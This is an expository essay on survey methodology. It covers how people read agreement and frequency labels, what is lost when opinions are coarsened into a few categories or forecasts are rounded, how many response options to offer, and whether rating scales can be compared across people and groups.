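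Numbers printed next to words can change how people interpret the words. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues asked a representative sample of Germans to rate their success in life on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Thirty-four percent chose one of the six lowest points when the scale ran from 0 to 10, compared with 13 percent when it ran from −5 to 5. Schwarz and Hippler report that people took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success next to 0, but failure next to −5.

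In a related experiment, judges guessed that a student who rated their academic success at −4 had failed twice as many exams as one who chose 2. Schwarz and Hippler call the two ratings equivalent, but on the scales just described, −4 is one step above the bottom and 2 is two steps above it. Part of the difference in the judges' guesses may therefore be reasonable, because −4 is the lower rating.

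A word's position on a list can also affect what people mean by it. Smith notes that when a scale doesn't clearly define its midpoint, people often treat the middle option as the midpoint, even if its wording is clearly positive, as in "good". Someone who ticks "often" in the middle of a five-point scale may therefore mean only that they do something about as much as other people.

### What "strongly agree" can mean

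Many attitude questions present a statement and ask how much the respondent agrees. Smith cites a review of 301 questions from an international survey programme, 92 of which used a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". People mean different numbers by the same frequency word, and this problem is worse with agreement scales because there is no count to compare the answers with. It isn't even clear what quantity the answers measure.

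People may tick "strongly agree" because their opinion is very favourable, because the issue is important to them or because they are certain of their opinion. Take the statement "The city should close its centre to cars." One resident would like to ban cars from the whole city but seldom thinks about it. A second thinks closing the centre would be slightly better than the present rules, but has a shop there and would decide their vote on this issue alone. A third has read a lot about traffic and is certain that closing the centre would be a small improvement. All three could tick "strongly agree", and a researcher who scores each answer as 5 can't tell them apart.

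Americans in Smith's pilot study judged how similar the pair "agree/disagree" was to five other pairs. They found "for/against" and "favor/oppose" the most similar, and "like/dislike" and "important/unimportant" the least. This suggests that people think of agreeing with something mainly as favouring it, not as caring about it. But this result is only about the word "agree", and people could still use "strongly" to show how much they care or how certain they are.

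A statement can also contain more than one claim. "The city should close its centre to cars to reduce pollution" combines two claims, that the city should close the centre and that doing so would reduce pollution. Someone who wants the centre closed for safety, but doubts that pollution would fall, agrees with only the first. Someone who expects cleaner air but worries about the shops agrees with only the second. Both might tick "somewhat agree", and so might a person who is mildly convinced of both claims. Better labels wouldn't separate these three views, so the researcher would have to ask two questions, one for each claim.

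People can also disagree with a statement for opposite reasons, because agreement measures how close their view is to the statement. A resident who wants to ban cars from the whole city may disagree with banning them only from the centre because it doesn't go far enough, and then gets the same score as a driver who opposes any restriction. Smith lists as an open question whether "completely agree" means the same about a moderate statement on the economy as about an extreme one on religion.

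### How far apart the agreement labels are

Researchers who score answers from 1 to 5 assume each step is the same change in opinion. To test this, Smith had 117 American adults rate 27 phrases on a 21-point scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement, and left out 14 people who couldn't do the task properly. The last column of the table shows where each label would lie if the steps between the two ends were equal.

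| Label | Average rating | With equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Agree | 16.0 | 14.5 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| Disagree | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Strongly disagree | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In Smith's ratings, the step from "neither" to "agree" is more than twice as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", which can change a comparison of averages. If everyone in one group agrees with a statement, while half of another group strongly agree and half neither agree nor disagree, both groups average 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. With Smith's ratings, the first group averages 16.0 and the second 14.4.

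The labels are also vague for individuals. When Smith asked people for the lowest and highest rating they would accept for a phrase, most gave a range. "Agree" averaged about 16 and might cover 14 to 18. The ranges were narrowest at the ends and in the middle of the scale and widest in between, as they are for probability words.

The unequal steps made little difference to correlations. Smith correlated 34 agree/disagree questions from two surveys with one another and with facts such as age and education, first scoring the answers from 1 to 5 and then using the measured ratings. Where the correlations changed, they usually became slightly weaker with the measured ratings. One possible reason is that people who see the labels as a scale treat the steps as equal, whatever the words mean on their own.

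In another part of the study, 72 percent of people gave steadily rising ratings to seven labels shown in order from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor of". Only 37 percent did so when the labels came in a mixed order. People therefore use the order of a scale to interpret its labels, so ratings of separate phrases may not show how respondents use those phrases in a survey.

The wording of the end labels can matter more than the spacing. Smith describes an invented population in which 55 percent of people lean towards agreement. If the options on that side are "completely agree" and "somewhat agree", 15 percent choose the stronger one. If they are "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree", 30 percent do. A researcher who used a different pair of labels in each of two countries with identical opinions would wrongly conclude that one country had more extreme opinions. Real translations can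 cause the same problem, since Germans rated "stimme zu", the usual equivalent of "agree", at about 17.5, while Americans rated "agree" at about 16.

Some researchers look for answer labels that are equally spaced in meaning. *Choosing Response Categories for Summated Rating Scales* (1976) measured common labels for agreement, evaluation and frequency with 107 students and recommended choosing labels at equal distances from each other. In *Constructing Equal Distance Response Anchors*, Casper (2013) looked for such labels for the many scales that management researchers use. Equally spaced labels could improve averages, but they wouldn't show whether "strongly agree" expresses favour, importance or certainty.

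### Do vague answers predict better?

Many survey researchers recommend asking for a number when the question has a numerical answer. One objection is based on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people store information. According to the theory, people often rely on a vague impression of a quantity instead of the exact figure. Someone who remembers only that they saw the doctor "a lot" last year would have to make up a number, but can report what they remember with a word such as "often".

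A word may also carry information that a count leaves out. A retired person who runs twice a week may say they run "often", while a marathon runner who does the same may say "sometimes". These answers would mislead a researcher who wants to know how much they run, but the comparison with other people that the answers reflect may be what matters for predicting whether they are satisfied with their fitness.

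Al Baghal's experiment with word lists compared the accuracy of answers in words and in numbers. He converted each student's words into the numbers that the student had given for them. On average, the word answers were off by about 3.7 times and the numerical answers by about 3.9, and both tracked the true frequency equally well. He concludes that words are generally as accurate as numbers or better, but the evidence for "better" is weak because the difference in error size was not significant. The students who answered in words also had an advantage that survey respondents lack, because they had six options for six true frequencies, and the average meanings of the options were close to those frequencies.

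In another test, Lu and colleagues compared patients' answers about how regularly they took their medicine with records from bottles that electronically logged each opening. Al Baghal reports that answers from "none of the time" to "all of the time" matched the records as well as percentages did, and that ratings from "very poor" to "excellent" matched them better than percentages did. The records make this useful evidence, but it doesn't show how words compare with simple counts, which surveys ask for more often than percentages.

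The largest comparison, *Is Vague Valid?* (Al Baghal, 2014), is about prediction. It used answers from 10,767 American college students in a 2006 survey. The students said how often they did 12 things, such as asking questions in class or discussing grades with an instructor, on a scale from "never" to "very often". At the end of the survey, they wrote how many times per day, week, month, term or year they had meant by each answer. Al Baghal combined the answers into two scales, one for active learning and one for contact with teachers, and correlated each with the students' grades, their satisfaction with college and whether they would choose the same college again.

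| Scale and form of answer | Grades | Satisfaction | Same college again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning, words | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Active learning, numbers | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Contact with teachers, words | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Contact with teachers, numbers | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The word answers predicted all three outcomes better, although all the correlations were small. The strongest was 0.27, so the scale accounts for only about 7 percent of the differences in satisfaction. The advantage remained when Al Baghal took age, sex and year of study into account. It also held at every level of mathematical ability among the 4,761 students whose test scores he had, so it doesn't seem to come only from students who are bad with numbers.

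Another possible explanation is that students who like their college are more willing to say that they "often" talk to their teachers, so the word predicts satisfaction partly because it already expresses it. But the words also predicted grades better, by about as much, and liking the college is a less obvious explanation for that. Still, the students reported their own grades, and confident students may describe both their grades and their efforts generously.

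The numerical answers were also at a disadvantage because the students always gave the words first and then translated them into numbers, rather than counting afresh. A student who meant three times a term but ticked "week" would have reported a figure 15 times too high, and a few converted answers came to impossible amounts, such as 50,000 times a week. Al Baghal removed the top 1 percent of answers, but less obvious mistakes would have stayed in and weakened the correlations. Asking a separate group of students a simple question about the past week might work better.

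Researchers who want to know which students are more satisfied have some reason to ask how "often" students talk to their teachers. A university that wants to know how many hours of teachers' time these conversations take needs a count, because words like "often" give only an order and students mean different amounts by the same word.

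## What is lost when an opinion is put on a few points

Suppose a survey asks whether a city should build a new bridge and offers five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Survey researchers use the term *coarsening* for replacing a finely graded opinion with a few categories. Coarsening can hide three differences between people who tick "agree". Some may favour the bridge more than others. Some may have a firm opinion, while others waver between mild opposition and strong support. And some may have no opinion, because they first heard of the bridge from the survey.

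### Distance within a category

We can calculate how much coarsening blurs the distances between opinions. Let a person's opinion be a number from 0 to 1, and divide that scale into K equal categories. A *cut point* is the level of opinion at which a person moves from one response option to the next, so five equal categories have cut points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The researcher scores each answer as the midpoint of its category. Someone with an opinion of 0.73 ticks the fourth option and gets a score of 0.7, which is an error of 0.03. If opinions spread evenly over the scale, the rest follows in four steps:

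1. Each category is 1/K wide, so the errors spread evenly between −1/(2K) and 1/(2K).
2. The variance of an evenly spread quantity is its width squared, divided by 12. The errors therefore have a variance of 1/(12K²), and the opinions have a variance of 1/12.
3. The errors average zero in every category, so they don't correlate with the scores. The variance of the opinions is then the variance of the scores plus the variance of the errors, which leaves the scores with 1/12 − 1/(12K²).
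4. The correlation between scores and opinions is the square root of the share of the variance that the scores keep, which is √(1 − 1/K²).

The last column of the table shows what happens to a correlation of 0.50 between the opinion and something that rises steadily with it, such as age.

| Options | Typical error | Correlation of score with opinion | A true correlation of 0.50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
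| 2 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 11 | 0.03 | 0.996 | 0.50 |

Five options lose very little, but only if opinions cover the whole scale evenly and everyone has the same cut points. If everyone's opinion of a popular museum lies between 0.6 and 1, all the answers fall into two of the five categories, and the correlation between opinions and answers drops to 0.87, the same as with two options. It is also doubtful that everyone has the same cut points, given how differently people read the labels.

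The calculation also treats a gap of 0.01 as equally unimportant everywhere on the scale. The risks of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 100 and one that affects 1 in 10,000 differ by less than 0.01, so five equal categories put both in the lowest one, and the correlation barely changes. But among a million patients, the first harms 10,000 people and the second harms 100. Even whole percentages don't help much, because 1 in 10,000 rounds to zero. Categories whose limits are ten times apart, like most of the European drug labels, separate the two risks but can't distinguish a 40 percent chance from an 80 percent one.

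### What rounding costs a forecaster

Forecasts are a good place to measure this loss, because events later show how accurate they were. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is p, and is calibrated, meaning that events they consider 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. If they report q instead of p, their expected score is:

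p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, their expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first part is unavoidable because the event itself is uncertain, and the second comes from reporting q instead of p. Someone who believes 90 percent but can only say "likely", which a reader takes as 75 percent, adds 0.0225 to an unavoidable 0.09, so their expected score is 25 percent worse. If beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, rounding them to the midpoints of K equal categories adds an average of 1/(12K²) to an unavoidable average of 1/6. That makes the average score 12.5 percent worse with two categories, 5.6 percent with three and 1 percent with seven.

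Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured this loss on real forecasts. They analyzed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers put percentages on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores. They used two categories to represent phrases such as "we assess", which imply only that something is probably true, and three to represent low, moderate and high confidence. They also tried seven equal categories and the seven ranges of the official American scale. The table shows how much worse the score became on the median question.

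| Forecasters | Official seven ranges | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

For the untrained forecasters, the average loss was 15.0 percent with two categories, 5.9 percent with three and 0.5 percent with seven equal ones. These figures are close to the 12.5, 5.6 and 1 percent calculated for forecasts that are evenly spread and perfectly calibrated. The match is partly luck, because real forecasts meet neither condition. Almost a fifth of the forecasts in the tournament were exactly 0 or 100 percent.

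The superforecasters' percentages are so large because their scores were close to zero before rounding. If someone gives an event a 2 percent chance and it doesn't happen, their score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25 percent raises the score to 0.0625, about 156 times as high, even though 25 percent is still on the right side of 50 percent.

Rounding forecasts to the seven ranges of the official American scale lowers a typical forecaster's accuracy by less than 1 percent, so the scale loses little as long as readers take its words as intended, which many don't. Friedman and colleagues measured how many categories forecasters could use by finding the smallest number at which rounding did no detectable harm. This number averaged 6.1 per question and was above seven for 42 percent of the questions. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 categories. An hour of training in probability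 added about two thirds of a category and working in a team added about half of one, while education and skill with numbers made no difference. These figures depend partly on the amount of data, since small losses are easier to detect in people who made more forecasts.

The benefit of precision near 0 and 100 percent depended on the forecaster. When Friedman and colleagues rounded ordinary forecasters' estimates below 14 percent to 7 percent, and those above 86 percent to 93 percent, the median score improved by 0.5 percent because rounding reduced their overconfidence. The same rounding made the superforecasters' median score 32 percent worse. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision brought especially large gains for very rare events, which fits the superforecasters' results much better than the ordinary forecasters'.

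The tournament shows what happens when a researcher rounds forecasters' numbers, but the forecasters didn't choose words. Someone who has only seven phrases to choose from may think about the question less carefully, or may pick a phrase because it points toward the event happening or not happening. The forecasters were also volunteers. They made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, so the results may not hold for forecasts several years ahead.

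### How many options people can use

Opinions can't be checked against an outcome, so survey researchers rely on indirect measures. Reliability is how consistent a person's answers are, over time or across questions on the same subject. Validity is how well the answers reflect what they are supposed to measure. GESIS, a German social science institute, counts the errors caused by offering few answer categories as part of a question's unreliability.

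In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000), 149 people, mostly students, rated five aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. They rated each aspect on 11 scales, ten with from 2 to 11 options and one that ran from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. They also gave an overall rating of the place and judged each scale from 0 (very poor) to 100 (very good).

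| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the same person's later answers | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with the overall rating | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Judged quick to use | 87 | 87 | 85 | 84 | 83 | 71 |
| Judged to let people express their feelings | 18 | 40 | 64 | 69 | 76 | 79 |

The two-option scale's correlation with the overall rating was 7 percent lower than that of the 101-point scale, a smaller drop than the 13 percent the formula predicts. Preston and Colman added up the answers to five questions, and rounding errors on separate questions partly cancel out. None of the differences in that row is statistically significant, and the overall rating was itself a number from 0 to 100, which may have favoured the longest scale. Above all, people noticed how little they could say with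 two options.

Larger surveys show a similar pattern. Singh (2023), in *ESS Mode Change*, analysed an experiment in 29 countries by the European Social Survey, a long-running study of attitudes. The scales had labels only at the ends, and average reliability was 0.82 with three options, 0.86 with five, 0.88 with seven and 0.90 with eleven. In another experiment, five fully labelled options were about as reliable as eleven with labels only at the ends (0.83 and 0.82). Singh considers such differences minor. If the reliability of both measures falls from 0.80 to 0.76, a true correlation of 0.50 between them shows up as 0.38 instead of 0.40.

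Singh's data also show that people don't answer a short scale by rounding the answer they would give on a long one. In 21 countries, the same people rated their ability to take part in politics from 0 to 10 and later on a scale of "not at all able", "a little able", "quite able", "very able" and "completely able". The survey also asked how confident they were and how easy they found taking part. After Singh stretched the short scale to the length of the long one, its averages were lower for all three questions in every country, by as much as 0.89 standard deviations. If people had rounded, the averages would have matched. The labels are a likely reason for the gap. "Quite able" is in the middle of the list but sounds positive, so someone who would give themselves 5 out of 10 may prefer "a little able".

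Better reliability doesn't always mean better validity. In *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?*, Simms, Zelazny and colleagues (2019) gave 1,358 undergraduates personality questions with 2 to 11 options or a slider. Answers were less precise with two to five options, and nothing improved beyond six, but validity did not follow this pattern. INPSY's *How do questionnaires measure* (2026) reports a clearer test from a Czech psychology institute. Hubatka, Cígler and Elek asked people about their height with questions such as whether they often have to stand on tiptoe to see better. According to *There's More to the Story*, an earlier version of the study, 846 people answered with two, six and ten options. Reliability rose with the number of options, but the answers agreed no better with people's actual height.

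People's habits in using scales, such as avoiding the ends, may explain why a longer scale makes their answers look more consistent without measuring their height any better. A longer scale lets these habits affect the answers more, and each person repeats the same habit on every question.

Surprisingly, agree/disagree questions can measure opinions less well when they offer more options. *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales* (Revilla, Saris and Krosnick, 2009; journal version 2014) analysed four experiments from the European Social Survey in 23 countries. People answered the same questions in two forms about an hour apart, which made it possible to separate the effect of the opinion from random error and from habits of using the scale. The opinion accounted for 53 percent of the variance in the answers with five options, 39 percent with seven and 38 percent with eleven.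 Random error was the same throughout, so the whole loss came from habits of using the scale.

Correlations between survey answers can rise as the answers get worse, so a researcher would not notice the decline from the correlations. Revilla and colleagues calculate that if two opinions have a true correlation of 0.40, the observed correlation would be 0.39 with five answer options and 0.48 with seven. With seven options, 0.32 of the 0.48 would come from each person using both scales in their own consistent way.

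The comparison isn't entirely fair, because all five options on the short scale had labels, while the longer scales had labels only at the ends. Using an earlier estimate of how much labels help, Revilla and colleagues put the figure for seven fully labelled options at 42 percent, still well below 53 percent. They expect more options to help when the answers describe the subject directly, such as "very bad" to "very good" for the economy, because people then don't have to translate their opinion into a level of agreement. *An overview of the scales' characteristics* likewise advises 6 to 11 options for such questions and no more than five for agreement.

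In *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025) used simulations to show how both patterns can arise. If people place themselves equally well on any scale, reliability rises with the number of options and then levels off. If they make larger errors on longer scales, reliability peaks at some number of options and then falls. That number depends on how fast the errors grow, which Sun and colleagues assumed and did not measure. By the coarsening formula, going from five options to seven reduces the error variance from 0.0033 to 0.0017, so an extra random error with a standard deviation of only 0.04, or 4 points on a scale of 100, would cancel the gain.

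Studies of this question still have inconsistent results, according to a 2024 review, *Does the Number of Response Categories Impact Validity Evidence in Self-Report Measures*. But nearly all the measured gains come from increasing the number of options from two to about six, where the formula also predicts most of the gain.

### The middle option and "don't know"

A survey that offers only "agree" and "disagree" counts people without an opinion as if they had one. Suppose 1,000 people are asked whether they agree that the city should build a bridge. Of these, 420 are for it, 180 are against it and 400 have never thought about it. If the 400 choose at random, about 200 of them will agree, and the survey will report about 62 percent support, although only 42 percent of the people support the bridge.

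People without an opinion may not choose at random, because some respondents agree with whatever statement they read. Revilla and colleagues list several explanations, including politeness, a belief that the researcher knows best, and a wish to finish with little effort. If all 400 agreed with whatever they read, 82 percent of all respondents would agree that the city should build the bridge. If the statement were that the city should not build it, 58 percent would agree, so two surveys of the same people could find majorities for opposite policies.

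A middle option such as "neither agree nor disagree" lets these 400 people answer without taking a side. But people who have weighed the matter and come out halfway also choose it, as do people with strong reasons on both sides. Simms, quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), regards it as a resting place. Suppose the supporters all score 4 on a five-point scale, the opponents 2 and the 400 without an opinion 3. The average is 3.24, which looks like mild support across the city, although a large part of the city has no opinion.

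Leaving out the middle option forces people who really are in the middle to pick a side, but Preston and Colman's results hint that adding one may be no better. The formula implies that three options should have done clearly better than two, yet answers on the three-point scale correlated slightly less with later answers and with the overall rating. The differences are too small to prove anything, but they are consistent with people using the middle of a three-point scale to avoid choosing.

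A "don't know" option separates people without an opinion from people in the middle. The European Social Survey doesn't offer one, and its interviewers record "don't know" only if a person says it unprompted. Usually less than 2 percent of people do. Some of the others must also lack settled views on some questions, since it takes some confidence to give an answer that isn't on the card. But when the option is offered, people who do have an opinion may choose it to save effort. Researchers can instead ask first whether the person has thought about the issue, though this adds a question.

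### Do finer scales add only false precision?

Simms argues that people can't use very fine scales. Few people could say why their support for a bridge is 73 out of 100 and not 71. In Simms's words, "Having a precise scale does not mean people can make precise estimates." On this view, a slider adds meaningless digits that mislead readers.

The way people round supports part of this argument. In the forecasting tournament, 49 percent of forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25 percent ended in 5, much like the answers in Kucharski's quiz. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) found strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey that asks older people for the percent chance of future events. *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022) followed the survey's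 respondents from 2002 to 2014 and found that each person's way of rounding stayed fairly stable. About half gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, and only about 5 percent did the opposite. Finer answers near the ends make sense, because 3 percent is three times the risk of 1 percent, while 51 and 53 percent are practically the same. People also chose 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5, probably because they were thinking in quarters.

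The answer 50 is the hardest to interpret. It may mean an even chance, a rounded 45, or "I have no idea". Manski and Molinari consider two reasons people might round, to keep the answer simple or to signal that their opinion is vague. They infer how much a person rounds from that person's other answers, then replace each answer with an interval. If all of someone's answers are 0, 50 or 100, a 50 from that person could stand for anything from 25 to 75. A 50 from someone who also gives answers such as 30 and 80 more plausibly means 45 to 55. The method can go wrong because a person may round more on subjects they know little about.

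Rounding also depends on the survey format. According to *Video in Survey Interviews*, more people gave rounded numbers to a live interviewer on video than in a web questionnaire. Someone who feels hurried may say 70 when they would have said 72 with more time. So rounded answers don't prove that people lack finer opinions.

People who use only multiples of ten on a 0–100 scale still have 11 values to choose from, more than most questionnaires offer. Meaningless digits also do little harm. Suppose a person can tell only which fifth of the scale their opinion lies in, and picks a random point within that fifth on a slider. If opinions are evenly spread, the correlation between the answer and the opinion is 1 − 1/K², where K is the number of equal parts of the scale the person can tell apart. For K = 5 the correlation is 0.96, slightly below the 0.98 from ticking one of five options.

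The tournament shows that fine distinctions can carry information, at least when skilled people put effort into a forecast. Survey opinions usually get much less thought. A researcher can later group answers from a fine scale, but can't recover distinctions that a five-point scale never recorded. However, the 0 to 100 scale was the slowest to use in Preston and Colman's study, and grouping the answers doesn't remove people's personal habits in using the scale. Readers may mistake 73 for a careful measurement, but the researcher can prevent that by reporting "about 70".

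### Answers given as ranges

People still pick a single point on a finer scale, so their answer doesn't show how wide a range they had in mind. The person who put the chance of moving house next year at somewhere between 40 and 65 percent had to tick "unlikely" or "likely". If they pick a value at random within that range each time they answer, and tick "likely" when it is above 50 percent, they will tick "likely" three times in five. The chance that they give the same answer twice is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent, compared with 50 percent if they had tossed a coin each time.

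One remedy is to let people answer with a range. In *Capturing richer information*, Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2021) have people draw an ellipse along a continuous line. Its position shows where the answer lies, and its width shows how far the answer extends. People with a firm opinion draw a narrow ellipse, those with a vague opinion draw a wide one, and those with no idea can cover the whole line.

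The width of a range can mean two things. If the question is when a builder put up a house, there is one right answer, and a range from 1920 to 1940 means the respondent doesn't know where in that period it falls. If the question is which room temperatures feel comfortable, the whole range from 19 to 23 degrees is the answer, and no further knowledge would narrow it. Ellerby and colleagues tested whether people use the width sensibly by changing things that ought to affect it, and the ranges changed as expected. People's ranges tended to be too narrow when there was one right answer they were unsure of, a familiar form of overconfidence, but the widths were about right when the answer was itself a range.

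*Fuzzy rating scales* record more detail by having the respondent mark first the range that fits their opinion completely, then a wider range that fits it at least to some degree. Straight lines between the two give a flat-topped curve, a membership function for the person's opinion instead of for a word. Someone might say that 60 to 70 fits their support for the bridge completely and that nothing below 45 or above 80 fits at all. Unlike a simple range, the curve falls off gradually at the ends and shows which part of the range the person favours.

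Ranges can also help researchers spot a bad question. If nearly everyone gives a wide range in answer to "Do you support the city's transport policy?", the wording may be too vague for anyone to answer precisely. When only one person gives a wide range, the cause is less clear. Ellerby and colleagues list lack of knowledge, natural variation in the thing being asked about, vagueness and an unclear question as possible causes. As with the ranges people give for words, a wide answer may also come from a less strict respondent, so the researcher may need to ask a follow-up question to find the cause.

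Respondents who answer with an ellipse have to learn an unfamiliar task and make at least two decisions per question instead of one. This may still be less work than giving an answer and then saying separately how sure they are. *DECSYS* (Ellerby, McCulloch and colleagues) describes software for collecting ellipses that is meant to replace such batteries of questions. In *A comparison of scale attributes between interval and semantic differential scales* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2019), people evaluated a range scale and an ordinary row of points between two opposite adjectives. They judged the two consistently, which suggests that they didn't find ranges much harder. The study compared impressions of the scales, so it doesn't show whether people would keep drawing careful ellipses through a hundred questions. An ellipse also needs a screen or paper, so in a telephone survey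 the interviewer would have to ask for the lowest and the highest value in turn.

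## Whether the same answer means the same thing from two people

A person who answers with a range still decides for themselves what "agree" requires. Suppose Anna's support for a new bridge is 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and she switches from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" at 0.60. Ben's support is 0.72, but he switches at 0.75. Anna ticks "agree" and Ben ticks "neither", so Anna ranks as the stronger supporter in the survey, even though Ben supports the bridge more and neither of them made a mistake.

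King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, use age to illustrate the problem. If a survey asked people whether they were elderly, middle-aged, young adults or children, someone in a country where few people live long might count as elderly from 40. A researcher who saw only the answers could then mistake a young population for an old one. Something similar seems to happen with health. King and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people in Kerala, the Indian state with the highest literacy and longevity, report the most illness in India, while people in Bihar, where medical care is poor, report the least. Americans report even more illness than Keralans.

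### Equal steps

Averaging answers can mislead even if everyone has the same cut points. Scoring three options 0, 1 and 2 assumes equal steps between them, and Smith's ratings of agreement labels showed how unequal the steps can be. Suppose everyone in group A chooses the middle option, while half of group B choose the lowest and half the highest. Both groups average 1, but their average opinions differ if the middle option isn't halfway between the other two.

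| Scores for the three options | Average of group A | Average of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0, 1, 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

All three sets of scores keep the options in the same order, but they give three different results. If the lower step is s and the upper step is t, group A averages s and group B averages (s + t)/2. Group B therefore leads whenever t is larger than s, and the answers don't show which step is larger.

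A group's average is the lowest score plus the sum, over all the steps, of each step's size times the share of people who got past it. A group with the larger share past every step has the higher average, whatever the step sizes. Here, group A has the larger share past one step and group B past another, so which average is higher depends on the step sizes.

*A Happy Probability* (2024), an Oxford working paper, distinguishes equal steps between scores from comparability, which means that one person's 7 out of 10 is the same as another's. Researchers can treat the scores like heights or incomes only if the scores have both properties.

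### The argument that any ranking can be reversed

Two economists, Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that surveys with a few ordered answers can't show which of two groups is happier on average. Their argument is about happiness, but it applies to any graded quantity that people report in a few categories:

1. Happiness varies by degrees, so an answer such as "pretty happy" covers a range of happiness.
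2. The answers show at most who is happier than whom, and not by how much. Any rescaling of happiness that keeps people in the same order fits the answers equally well.
3. To estimate a group's average, a researcher has to assume a shape for its happiness. The usual methods assume a bell curve or something close to it.
4. If two groups' bell curves have different spreads, the group with the wider curve has more people at the very bottom and also more at the very top.
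5. Estimated spreads are practically never equal in large samples.
6. Stretching the bottom of the scale enough puts the wider group behind, and stretching the top enough puts it ahead.
7. The ranking of the two averages therefore depends on the scale the researcher chose.

Bond and Lang give an example in which group B looks happier than group A. They place the boundaries between the three answers at 0 and 1 and fit a bell curve to each group.

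| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Estimated average | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Estimated standard deviation | 0.59 | 0.68 |

A larger share of group B is past each of the two steps, so group A can't come out ahead however the three answers are scored. But group B's curve is wider, so its unhappiest 13 percent are less happy than the unhappiest 13 percent of group A. A researcher can stretch the bottom of the scale by replacing each level of happiness h with −e^(−ch), where a larger c stretches it more. With the estimates in the table, group A overtakes group B once c passes about 1.7. At that value, a fall in happiness counts five to six times as much as an equal fall starting one unit higher, where a unit is the width of "pretty happy".

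This reversal depends on a guess about how unhappy the people who ticked "not too happy" are, since their answers don't show this. Bond and Lang can reply that researchers who fit bell curves make the same guess, and shouldn't accept it only when it gives the result they expected.

The choice of scale can greatly change results in real data. *Is Mexico really the world's happiest country?* (Bond, 2014) describes a ranking of 57 countries in which Ghana was the happiest when Bond and Lang stretched the top of the scale and the third least happy when they stretched the bottom, with c at 2 both times. Iraq ranked low in both cases. In the United States, average happiness fell slightly as income per person rose, a well-known puzzle. Bond and Lang found that stretching the bottom with c at about 0.7 was enough to remove the decline, and that this leaves happiness less skewed than American incomes.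 In a 2016 draft of their article, they could reverse the finding that married people are happier than people who never married, but only with a rescaling they considered implausible.

### How extreme the rescaling has to be

The premise that every order-preserving rescaling is equally good is the weakest, because other evidence can show that some are more plausible. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) measure how far a set of scores departs from equal steps. They set the length of the whole scale to 1, take the standard deviation of the steps, and divide it by the largest possible standard deviation. The result, C, is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. Both unequal sets of scores in the three-option example have a C of 0.33.

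Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 British and American adults to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. They then saw a line with a slider for each number, set at random positions between fixed ends, and moved the sliders to show how far apart the numbers had been in their minds. Among the 883 people who passed checks on attention and understanding, C averaged 0.17 after corrections for people who meant to space the numbers equally and people who didn't bother to move the sliders far enough. Random slider positions would give a C of about 0.3. About 36 percent said they had wanted equal steps, and few had a C above 0.5.

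Someone who arranges numbers on a line may be showing what they know about numbers rather than how they judged their life. To avoid this problem, Kaiser and Lepinteur also used surveys that asked people to rate their height from 0 to 10 and then give it in ordinary units. The average height at each rating showed the real size of the steps between ratings. C was 0.14 for height in both surveys that included the question, and 0.17 and 0.24 for weight. These figures carry over to life satisfaction only if people use the scale the same way for it as they do for height and weight.

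Agreement scales may be less evenly spaced than numbered ones. Smith's ratings of the five agreement labels give a C of about 0.26, so 0.2 looks too low as a general upper limit on plausible values of C, even if people space the labels more evenly when they see them as a list.

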